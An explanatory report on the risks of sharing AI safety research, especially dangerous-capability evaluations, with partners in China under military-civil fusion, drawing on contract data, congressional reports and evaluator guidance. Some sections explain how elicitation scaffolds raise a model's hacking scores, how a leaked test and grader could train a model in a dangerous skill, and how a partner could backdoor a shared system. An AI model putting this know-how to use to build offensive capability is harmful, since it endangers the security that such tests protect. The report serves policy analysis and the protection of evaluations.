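# Sharing AI safety research with countries that practise military-civil fusion

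## What is military-civil fusion, and why does it affect AI safety research?

Military-civil fusion is a state programme to move technology, people and resources between civilian institutions and the armed forces. In English the phrase nearly always refers to China's policy. AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Military-civil fusion affects this research because safety researchers in different countries share tests and findings, and some of them work at universities that also serve the military.

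Suppose a researcher in Britain has written a test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks. She has not published it, because developers could then train their models on the questions and the scores would mean little. A colleague at a Chinese university offers to run the test on several Chinese models. He works only on civilian AI safety, but another of the university's laboratories, in the same building, does research for the navy. Whether she should send him the test depends partly on what the naval laboratory could learn from it and how likely the laboratory is to get it.

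Her test is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators also use elicitation techniques, which are prompts, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance, since a model that fails only because someone prompted it badly may still be dangerous. Safety researchers can also share interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and methods for alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer. They can also share incident data, which are records of harm, near-harm or unauthorised behaviour that an AI system has caused. Any of these may be dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes. Sharing them raises concern about capability leakage, which happens when shared safety work gives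 the recipient knowledge that strengthens its AI systems or weapons programmes.

### Where the Chinese policy came from

China has pursued some version of military-civil fusion since the early 1980s, at first under the name military-civil integration (*junmin jiehe*). Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from the late 1970s, wanted economic growth and military modernisation to support each other. Early on, this mostly meant converting arms factories to make civilian goods. The military was slow to draw on civilian industry. Through the 1990s and 2000s, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, kept buying from state-owned arms makers, and private firms struggled to raise the capital or build the skills to compete. Corruption and familiarity also kept some generals loyal to their old suppliers, according to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021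 report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Xi Jinping adopted the newer term, *junmin ronghe* or military-civil fusion, and made the policy a national strategy. In January 2017 he created a central commission for it within the Communist Party's Central Committee, with himself as chair. Below the commission, several older bodies do much of the practical work. The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), a civilian agency, oversees the defence industry. On the military side, the Equipment Development Department and the Science and Technology Commission fund research. Both belong to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

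Kania and Laskai read this high-level attention as a sign of trouble, because leaders would not keep relaunching a policy that had worked. They describe the "fusion" of 2021 as mostly an aspiration. However, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that the programme concentrates on emerging technologies, including AI, in which American advantage is not assured.

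The policy comes closest to safety research in universities. Seven of them, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, have served the armed forces for so long that they are known as the "seven sons of national defence". A foreign researcher can look up those seven, but other universities with military ties are harder to identify. SASTIND has designated a growing number of ordinary universities for "joint construction", a form of official backing for their defence work, and many others have opened defence laboratories, often with money from the two military organs. CNAS counted several hundred universities with at least one military tie, whether funding, military students, defence research or a dedicated laboratory. Tsinghua University, perhaps the country's most prestigious, does classified military research. The British researcher's case is therefore plausible,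 and a rule against dealing with any university that has a military tie would exclude a large part of Chinese academic science.

### What the policy orders and what it only encourages

Kania and Laskai found no law that makes fusion a legal duty, though American officials have often described it as one. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". The investor Peter Thiel had cited a change in China's constitution, but the change, made in October 2017, was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds party members and lists fusion among the strategies for officials to carry out. A draft law on fusion reached the national legislature's agenda in 2018 but had made little progress by 2020. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal basis was holding the programme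 back.

The orders apply to officials and party members, while the state mostly offers everyone else money and access. Between 2015 and 2021, Chinese authorities and investors set up more than 35 funds for firms involved in military-civil fusion, with a combined target of about $68.5 billion, although some of the funds may never have raised or spent what they announced. The military also ran technology contests and opened online platforms where private firms can bid for contracts. Still, Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only about 2 percent of private high-tech firms did any defence work. Some state rules hindered fusion by denying the necessary licences to firms with foreign investors.

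The state can also compel cooperation. Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law gives citizens, companies and institutions a duty to safeguard national security, worded vaguely enough to cover almost any request. If the military badly wants something a company holds, officials can get it without citing a statute. CNAS doubts that this happens routinely, or that it could work as a general method, because modern weapons depend on thousands of suppliers who have to cooperate willingly. Companies also stall. When regulators demanded user data from the ride-hailing firm Didi, it eventually handed the data over as paper printouts. On this account, the colleague in the example would be under no standing order to pass on every file he receives, but he would have little protection if somebody asked him for one.

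That account dates from January 2021, and Beijing has pushed the policy further since. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee resolved to spur fusion by reforming defence science and industry, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Task & Purpose, an American military news site, reported the Pentagon's view that Chinese leaders have made fusion part of a broader concept, an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Euclera's English translation of the March 2026 Five-Year Plan outline has a chapter with a very similar title, so searching official texts only for "military-civil fusion" will miss part of the policy.

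It is unclear whether the new push will succeed. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (2026) treats the return of familiar measures as evidence that past reforms achieved little, but it also reports that new regulations to compel compliance came out alongside the plan. If officials enforce them, military-civil fusion may no longer rely mainly on incentives, as it did in 2021.

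### How the United States, Russia and Europe draw on civilian AI

The United States gets civilian technology into its forces mainly by paying for it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and similar bodies have funded university and company research for decades, and the integrated circuit, GPS and the internet came out of that research. A newer office, the Defense Innovation Unit, tries to attract commercial technology firms. Amazon and Microsoft competed hard for a large Pentagon cloud contract, and in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for using AI models in military work, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

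Russia relies on state direction. State corporations, the largest of which is Rostec, own most of the arms industry. In 2018 the defence ministry opened Era, a research campus on the Black Sea where conscripts with science degrees work on military technology, including AI.

Europe used to keep civilian and military research apart and is now deliberately joining them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the change in a 2026 backgrounder on what it calls "dual-use by design" research, in which scientists consider and enable both civilian and military applications from the outset. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021–27, funds only work that focuses exclusively on civil applications, and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. Most German universities have adopted "civil clauses", promises to do research only for peaceful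 purposes.

That separation is under strain from rearmament and from the example of Ukraine, which brought civilian drone technology into its military procurement. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the next Horizon programme, for 2028–34, to support dual-use work. An EU regulation of December 2025 exempted start-ups in one innovation fund from the civil-only rule. In Bavaria, a court case that ended in March 2026 established that the state may not force universities to cooperate with the military but may forbid them to adopt civil clauses. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, an expert report for the EU, goes further and recommends dual use by design for the whole research programme, along with ethics and safety committees in research institutions.

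SIPRI sees risks in this similar to those Western governments raise about China. As more research groups produce knowledge with military value, it can leak from more places to people who should not have it. The term "dual-use" can also mislead. Export-control law uses it for civilian goods, software and technology with potential military applications, but research that a funder labels dual-use by design does not automatically fall under those controls. If the Horizon proposal passes, a Chinese scientist may have reason to ask the same question about a laboratory in Munich that the British researcher asks about the one in China.

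### The charge of hypocrisy

The Chinese government makes roughly this argument about the United States, and the argument has some merit. Chinese scholars use the term *junmin ronghe* for the American system too, and many think the United States has achieved more fusion than any other country. Much of the Chinese programme openly copies the American one. For example, China's military has run contests in the style of DARPA and set up an outreach group in Shenzhen that resembles the Defense Innovation Unit. Kania described this borrowing in *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) and asked readers to consider both the parallels and the differences.

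People usually reply that the two systems differ in how far the state can compel companies and how much it keeps secret. An American company that objects to a government demand can go to court or to the press. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, and continued to seek other military work. CNAS identifies the rule of law and public accountability as the parts of the American model that China cannot copy under its current system.

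The point about compulsion is correct, but it covers fewer cases than it first seems to. The United States can also coerce firms. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, the president can require them to put defence orders first. If firms in China also cooperate mainly because of incentives, then the two systems usually work in fairly similar ways and differ when someone refuses to cooperate.

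Secrecy is a weaker basis for distinguishing China from the United States, because American laboratories also do classified research and many Chinese institutions advertise their military ties. Chinese institutions that do not advertise such ties are harder to assess. The fusion funds publish little about their results, and outsiders still disagree about how much Huawei does for the PLA. A Chinese institution may therefore be doing military work even if outsiders have found no evidence of it.

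### Why the uncertainty matters

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, uses international relations theory to explain this difficulty. "Dual-use distinguishability" is its term for how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. This depends partly on the technology, and Kot adds that it also depends on how far the country holding it subordinates private business to the state and how closely that country's civilian and military industries are intertwined. Where both are high, other states cannot rely on a civilian label, so they prepare for the technology to be used militarily, and that country sees their preparations as hostile.

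Kot tests his theory on American export policy. From the 1990s the US government approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. As the line between the two blurred, officials found that policy harder to sustain and moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot prove a general theory, and that contrasting American free markets with Chinese state capitalism risks a false dichotomy. Still, his mechanism fits the British researcher's position well. Under the older approach she would have needed to know only that her colleague was honest and his project civilian, whereas under the newer one she would also have to consider the institutions around him.

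Interest in sharing extends beyond academics. In September 2026 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, told a forum in Beijing that countries should "strengthen risk assessment, experience sharing" and rule-making, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. An invitation from a defence minister will reassure some researchers and alarm others.

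### Four risks of cooperation

"Helping the Chinese military" is too vague a fear to guide a decision about one particular file. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer something more usable. They noticed that the standard advice to academics (check the partner's identity, look for military links, consult the control lists) says little about the technology itself, and they set out four risks that apply to safety research in particular:

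- Cooperation may advance the global frontier, meaning the best that any AI system can do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of alignment training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers, improves safety and performance together.
- It may advance a rival relative to oneself. Evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" raises its scores on many tasks, and anyone who learns such a trick can use it to get more out of their own models.
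- It may expose other sensitive information, about matters outside AI. Two countries that jointly estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a national network may have to discuss how that network is built.
- It may give an opening for harmful acts. A partner with access to a shared system could plant a backdoor in it, a hidden way to get in or take control later.

The list comes from reasoning about what rival states might fear, with some help from game theory. It does not measure how often any of these things has happened, and Bucknall and colleagues do not claim it is complete. They applied it to four kinds of joint work. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification (technical means of checking a claim about an AI system without trusting whoever makes it) and shared protocols (including common standards for reporting incidents) than on shared infrastructure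 and evaluations. Interpretability was not one of the four, so anyone who wants to judge it has to apply the list themselves.

Fusion raises some of the four risks more than others. The first, an advance in the global frontier, reaches every armed force that can read the paper, whether or not the co-author's country practises fusion. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this risk can be a reason not to do a piece of research even alone. Fusion increases the second risk most, because a civilian laboratory's gain may also become the military's. The third and fourth depend largely on who else can see what the partner sees, and fusion tends to increase the number of people who can. If the British researcher's colleague worked in Toronto, her test would advance the frontier by the same amount, but she would have far less reason to think about the laboratory downstairs.

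## How much civilian AI research reaches the military?

Nobody has a reliable figure. The available records are partial, and each covers a different route: contract notices, co-authored papers, the text of laws, and a few military papers that name the AI model they built on. The contract notices are the most useful because they come from the PLA itself and show who did paid work for it.

### Contracts with firms and universities

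The largest public collection of notices comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024 in which the PLA named the winner of an AI-related contract. They searched by keyword, had a language model judge separately whether each project involved AI, and checked by hand wherever the two methods disagreed. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including drones, virtual-reality systems and data labelling.

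At least 3,789 organisations bid for this work and 1,560 won at least one contract. The CSET team researched the 338 that won two or more. In the table, "nontraditional vendors" are companies that report no state ownership.

| Repeat winners, 2023–24 | Organisations | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
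| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors thus make up 72 percent of the repeat winners, but they won 764 contracts, a little over a quarter of all the notices, and took in less than half as much money as the state-owned firms. Their true share of contracts may be higher, since CSET did not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only once.

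"Nontraditional" is also a looser category than "private", because it depends on what companies disclose about themselves. The most successful of these vendors, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has been on the US Entity List since 2019 (foreign organisations on the list may not receive controlled American goods without a licence). iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group.

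The sums are small compared with China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. About three-quarters of the notices list a price, and those prices total $535.5 million over two years. The real total is almost certainly larger because the notices leave out classified purchases.

University contracts matter more to a safety researcher than company contracts. Research institutions won 423 contracts, slightly more than half of which went to institutions outside the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "seven sons", the two groups with the longest defence records. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua won seven. One of Tsinghua's was for software to generate virtual adversarial targets for drones, which CSET thinks may help to stress-test the drones' targeting. Chin describes some of the Shanghai work in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*: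 a maritime "kill web" (a network linking many sensors to many weapons), tracking of fast-moving targets, and rapid design of underwater drones. McFaul and colleagues stress that contracts like these are for military applications, not basic research.

Some of the universities that won contracts would have looked harmless to a foreign partner. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, publishes a tracker that rates Chinese universities by their defence links. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 29 were rated high or very high, 14 were rated medium or low, and eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the tracker, won one for a prototype that helps swarms navigate together.

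*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a second CSET study, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. The requests include systems to support commanders' decisions, algorithms to recognise submarines from sonar, and a platform to simulate social engineering (manipulating people into giving away secrets). Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and CSET thinks the PLA published them in such detail to attract companies that had never worked for it. However, a request does not show that anyone delivered a working system. The originals have also gone offline and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check its reading.

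Together, the two studies show that civilian institutions do paid military AI work and that some of these institutions are universities with ordinary international partnerships. Neither study shows that research done for civilian purposes reached the military. A professor who takes a navy contract presumably draws on what she knows, including what she learned from foreign colleagues, but a contract notice does not record that.

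### Joint research and shared staff

Civilian universities also have standing agreements with the defence industry. According to McFaul and colleagues, Shanghai Jiao Tong has research agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and Tsinghua has strategic cooperation agreements with two state aerospace groups. The worry for foreigners is that their work in a joint laboratory with such a university could reach the defence industry.

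*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese collaborators. Just over half, more than 700, involved a Chinese institution with ties to the defence sector. A committee press release later that month put the number at about 800 and called the partners "Chinese military entities". That phrase is much stronger than the report's wording supports, and many of the partners were universities.

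The committee's best evidence of an actual transfer is a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It credits a 12-year partnership between an American professor and a Chinese institution with helping China to develop materials for advanced weapons. If the document is genuine, a Chinese state body has confirmed that foreign research helped China's weapons programme. But that research was in materials science, and the committee's two lead case studies concern hypersonic flight and high-yield explosives. The committee lists AI among the sensitive fields but gives no comparable case for it.

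The committee is also a party to the dispute over what researchers may share. AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* attributes the report to the committee's Republicans. The report accompanies a bill, the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with certain foreign institutions. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), on institutes that American and Chinese universities run together, is also a majority staff report. The counts may still be right, but the people who chose the cases wanted a particular law and had little reason to look for collaborations in which nothing leaked.

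In response to a September 2024 report from the House Select Committee on the CCP, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. The committee's newest report, on Harvard, came out in August 2026. The summary in the committee's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026) describes a Harvard compliance official declining to rule out research with the Chinese military, but it doesn't mention AI research.

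There is less evidence on researchers who hold posts both in China and abroad. *Fox in the Henhouse* lists Chinese government directives that encourage scholars abroad to take part-time posts in Chinese universities and state laboratories and to use foreign equipment for research at home. It also cites a 2018 analysis reporting that one such programme had involved 18,000 people in more than 7,000 projects. Neither the directives nor the totals show how many of these people worked on AI, or for the military.

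People also move between the civilian and defence sectors. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA's Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, so expertise from the defence sector returned to it through a private company. CSET calls this one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying a complete weapons system.

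### Legal duties to help the state

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its scope is disputed. Those who favour restrictions on China tend to read it as giving the state power to obtain anything a Chinese laboratory holds. On a narrower reading, the duty covers only intelligence work, and much of what an army would find useful in a research paper has nothing to do with intelligence.

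The dispute matters less to the British researcher than it seems, because the 2015 National Security Law already makes it hard for her colleague to refuse an official request. The existence of a legal power is also weak evidence of how often officials use it. A naval laboratory that wanted a test of hacking ability could simply offer his university a contract, and the CSET figures suggest such contracts are routine.

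### Open papers and downloaded models

Military researchers also have access to public civilian research. The clearest documented cases involve open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on a system called ChatBIT, according to a report in The Japan Times (2024) based on a Reuters review of the paper. They adapted Llama 2 13B, an early model from the American company Meta, to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for operational decisions. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured performance or say whether the system had been put into service, as Taipei Times (2024) noted. Jamestown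 Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* treats the demonstrations as successful, though the system may never have been used outside the laboratory.

By 2025 the PLA was turning to Chinese models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents, issued over six months, for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models openly. Private firms won most of the contracts. A senior engineer who had worked on two Chinese fighter jets said his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

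The same Jamestown Foundation article calls adoption "nascent". The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so dozens of notices in six months is a very small share. Some PLA experts also complain that one DeepSeek model sometimes produces unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and concluded that the military was using more contractors that claim to run only on Chinese-made hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. BusinessWorld (2025) reported that Reuters could not independently confirm this.

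Other armed forces also adapt commercial AI models. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes, with American examples, how AI companies work with states and militaries to do this using military data. It also argues that withholding a model's parameters gives limited protection, because an outsider who can only query the model can still use its answers to train a replica.

A military can use published research without a partner, a contract or a law. In a report on Chinese students at American universities, the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that military-civil fusion "actively exploits open-source science, turning even basic findings into weapons advancements". Even if that is entirely right, it is no reason to avoid a Chinese co-author on a paper that will be public anyway, although joint work can still pass on know-how that the paper leaves out.

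### The case that fusion is overstated

The same studies support much of the sceptics' case. Among the 15 organisations with the most contracts in the CSET data, 11 were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence affiliations. Just 25 organisations won 23 percent of all the contracts. The state groups are still protected from competition for major weapons, and newcomers face high barriers to entry. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the new firms' success. China's civilian technology sector grew enormously over the same years, and some of its companies might have sold to the army without encouragement. Earlier Chinese estimates that only about 2 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work also support the sceptics.

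In CSET's data, nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as the state firms' 63 percent. These rates seem to contradict the sceptics, but they leave out many losing bids, because the notices list only the three most competitive bids for each contract. They also leave out any company that could not get permission to bid.

Sceptics also object that an author's affiliation does not show that knowledge was transferred. The House committee counted co-authored papers, but a collaboration with someone at Beihang University, which has military ties, may have taught the military nothing it could not have read in the journal. Knowledge may not even have flowed towards China.

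Both objections weaken the claim that fusion works as a national strategy, but they are less useful to someone deciding about one laboratory. A university with 15 military AI contracts is a military supplier whether or not the policy succeeds elsewhere, and a foreign partner would want to know which departments hold the contracts.

### Has anyone documented military use of safety research?

None of the studies and reports described here documents the PLA using AI safety research, as distinct from AI research in general, for military purposes, but none was designed to find such a case. CSET grouped contracts by supplier and requests by military task, the House committee looked at funding and co-authors, and the Jamestown Foundation followed particular models.

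A few items resemble safety research. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for an "uncertainty analysis module and verification environment" for deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. CSET thinks the work probably helps to assess how robust certain systems are, and a civilian safety researcher could have proposed a similar project. In a request for deepfake detection (identifying faked images and video), the PLA sought three benchmark datasets, which are a form of evaluation. PLA-linked writers on DeepSeek worry about decisions that nobody can explain, and say that DeepSeek's claimed interpretability must pass military-grade verification.

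The PLA evidently wants AI that it can test, explain and rely on, as any army would, so its engineers plausibly read safety papers. But this interest does not show that they have used one, and the Beijing Jiaotong project may not have drawn on any foreign work.

CSET's search terms included the Chinese words for interpretability, explainability and adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it), so it had a good chance of finding public contracts with those words in their titles. But CSET did not publish a count by topic, so its report doesn't show how many there were.

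The answer also depends on what counts as safety research. Developers normally give chat models alignment training before releasing them, so an army that downloads one also gets the results of that training. In this loose sense, the PLA probably already uses safety research, as does anyone who uses a chatbot.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Public notices exclude classified work, and a supplier that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only ones, so the more sensitive follow-up work is likely to go unreported. Reading published research leaves even less trace than contracting does. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper about it.

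How much the lack of known cases tells us depends on how likely it is that the PLA's use of safety research would have come to light. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that someone starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that the PLA has used such research. If that use would have come to light only one time in ten, finding no case should lower her estimate to about 47 percent. If it would have come to light eight times in ten, her estimate should fall to about 17 percent. The lower detection rate would be reasonable for engineers who quietly read papers, and the higher one for a large programme of public contracts. The PLA's secrecy is not evidence that it does use safety research, either.

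## What does a shared evaluation method give away?

Researchers usually share an evaluation as a package of files, some of which give away far more than others. A typical package has five parts. The question set contains the tasks. The elicitation method consists of the evaluators' prompts, tools and settings. The grader is a program or marking guide that determines whether an answer passes. Transcripts record everything the model wrote and did during the test. The aggregate score is a single number, such as the share of tasks the model solved.

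Bucknall and colleagues, who drew up the four risks of cooperation, assessed evaluations as a single area. The table rates each part of an evaluation separately against those risks, for a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking. The ratings are rough judgements because nobody has measured these risks. Nearly every rating would be low for a test of whether a model gives false or biased answers.

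| Part | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low | Medium, or high if there are many tasks | High in biology, chemistry, nuclear and cyber fields | Low |
| Elicitation method | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Grader | Low | Medium, or high if it is automatic | Medium, or high if it contains correct answers | Low |
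| Transcripts | Low | High where the model succeeded | High | Medium |
| Aggregate score | Very low | Very low | Low | Very low |

Most entries in the last column are low because files alone give a partner few opportunities to exploit. The danger rises when two teams test together and one gets access to the other's models or computers.

### How elicitation raises performance

Evaluators work hard to elicit a model's capabilities because an attacker would do the same. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims for the performance that a motivated bad actor could get from a model with a comparable amount of extra work. A good elicitation method is therefore close to what such an actor would want. DeepMind also sees no clear point at which to stop working on elicitation, because some further improvement is always possible.

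The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. An evaluator can prompt the model to break a problem into steps, give it a command line or internet access, or have it write several answers and pick the best. She can also build a scaffold, a program that guides the model through repeated attempts. She tries one of these, reads the transcripts to see where the model still fails, changes something and reruns the test. The model itself can stay the same throughout. At the end she has a set of prompts and programs that anyone with the same model can use.

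Suppose a model solves 20 percent of the tasks in the British researcher's hacking test with a plain prompt, and 45 percent with her team's tools. If she sends the tools to her colleague in China and he uses them with the same model, his score rises by 25 percentage points without any further training. Sending him only her score would not improve the model's performance.

He would gain the full 25 points only if he had nothing better than a plain prompt. If his own tools already reached 40 percent, hers would gain him only 5. Her tools might also help less with a different model, since AISI finds that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

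OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a real gain of the same size, on puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The official test software threw away the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, and the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

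OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than the official result, and the score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not the share of games it solves. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a large effect of the same kind. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a newer model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 98.6 percent with software that used OpenAI's memory features, both at maximum effort. The second run also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

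Both of OpenAI's settings are ordinary features of its products, so nobody leaked a secret. But the case shows that an elicitation method can be simple enough for a competent engineer to build from the description "keep the reasoning and summarise the old moves". Withholding the code therefore protects little if the paper's methods section contains the idea.

*Issue Brief*, a set of reporting guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that many experts wanted elicitation methods made public but that there was no consensus. The compromise was to keep the details within trusted networks and to publish, at most, general principles or the number of hours spent. That works for a complicated scaffold, but if the method is a one-sentence trick, publishing the general principle may reveal all of it.

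How much a rival gains depends on what other resources it lacks. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would have. A Chinese developer that cannot buy enough advanced chips because of American export controls might value that gain more than an American company would. However, AISI showed in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changes the capability it measures, and anyone who wants that part of the gain has to pay for the computing.

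Knowledge can also flow the other way. For the mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within the standards agency NIST, used a prompt published by the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai. Scores were 5–10 percent lower without it. Developers often know best how to get results from their own models, so a foreign evaluator's tools may help an army that downloads a model more than the company that made it.

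### When a test becomes a training target

A good test of a dangerous skill contains much of what a developer needs to teach a model that skill. RAND, an American think tank, made this point about cyber offence in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

In rough outline, the developer would have the model attempt each task many times and use the grader to mark every attempt. A training program would then adjust the model to make the kind of attempt that passed more likely, and the developer would repeat the cycle with the improved model. The developer wouldn't need a human expert to judge the answers, because the people who wrote the grader have already done that work.

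Whether this succeeds depends on the test. Thirty questions are too few to teach a model much, but a developer can still use them to find out which of two versions is better at the dangerous task. Bucknall and colleagues list this use as a separate risk, because a quantitative test can guide someone who is trying to build the capability. Larger sets are better for training. Graders that give partial credit also help, because a model that fails a task can still learn from how far it got. ExploitBench, a public cyber benchmark that CAISI used on GLM-5.2, has only 41 software flaws but checks for 16 separate signs of progress. American academics published it openly, so people in the field differ over how much caution such tests need.

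A developer who trains on a leaked test may also produce a model that has memorised the answers and learned little else. This ruins the test without making anyone more dangerous. It was the British researcher's original reason for not publishing, but it is a weaker reason to worry about a navy. A published test can also be spoiled without any developer training on it. NIST warns that AI agents with internet access may find the solutions on sites that host the benchmark.

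Developers can also use a test to train a model to be less dangerous. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes it as both a test and a tool for developing "unlearning" methods, which remove such knowledge from a model. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests can also help a developer make it refuse more of them. The British researcher has reason to treat a test of safeguards differently from a test of skill, because a naval laboratory that trained a model to pass her safeguards test would get a less useful model.

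### What the questions reveal about defenders

A question set can leak information to someone who never runs it. To write a test about biological weapons, experts decide which threats they think are realistic, choose questions about the steps they expect to stop an unskilled person, and establish the correct answers. A reader can infer these judgements from the test. The topics show which threats worry the experts, the gaps may show what they have overlooked, and the answers confirm facts the reader might otherwise have doubted.

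The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information hazards, where true information can help someone do harm, from attention hazards, where publicity can point people towards a danger they had not considered. Its guidelines recommend publishing one example question from a test, with details such as the name of the virus removed. They recommend sharing a full description of the threat only within trusted networks, and not widely even there if the threat is among the most severe.

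The industry guidelines mainly address misuse by malicious people, and the risks from a rival state are different. A country with its own weapons scientists would probably learn little biology from another country's test, but it could learn which attacks that country expects or which weaknesses in its software the defenders have already found. The risk grows when government specialists help to write the questions, which could then reflect sensitive knowledge even if no single question is secret. According to NIST, CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models used some private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Some weapons-related tests may also need an export licence.

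How much a shared evaluation method gives away depends partly on the design of its grader. CAISI has a private test of biological safeguards that scores whether a model answers a sensitive question and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A grader like this does not need a file of verified dangerous answers, but a model can score badly on it for confidently giving useless advice.

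### What evaluators publish and what they keep back

Evaluators already share some parts of their evaluation packages more openly than others, and they are most open with the software. AISI released Inspect, its toolkit for building and running tests, in May 2024. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that successful collaboration on testing needed "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". A companion collection now offers more than 200 ready-made tests. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which covers topics such as running untrusted code safely and hosting very large models. AISI says it is opening its methods and infrastructure "where we can".

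Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation on frameworks like Inspect probably avoids the main leakage risks of evaluations. That seems broadly right, although the software includes some elicitation. When CAISI tested the DeepSeek V4 Pro model in April 2026, it used Inspect's built-in agent, a ready-made scaffold that anyone can download. Sharing a basic scaffold gives little away because every serious developer already has one. Sharing tools that a team has spent months tuning for a particular attack would give away more, even if they run on the same framework.

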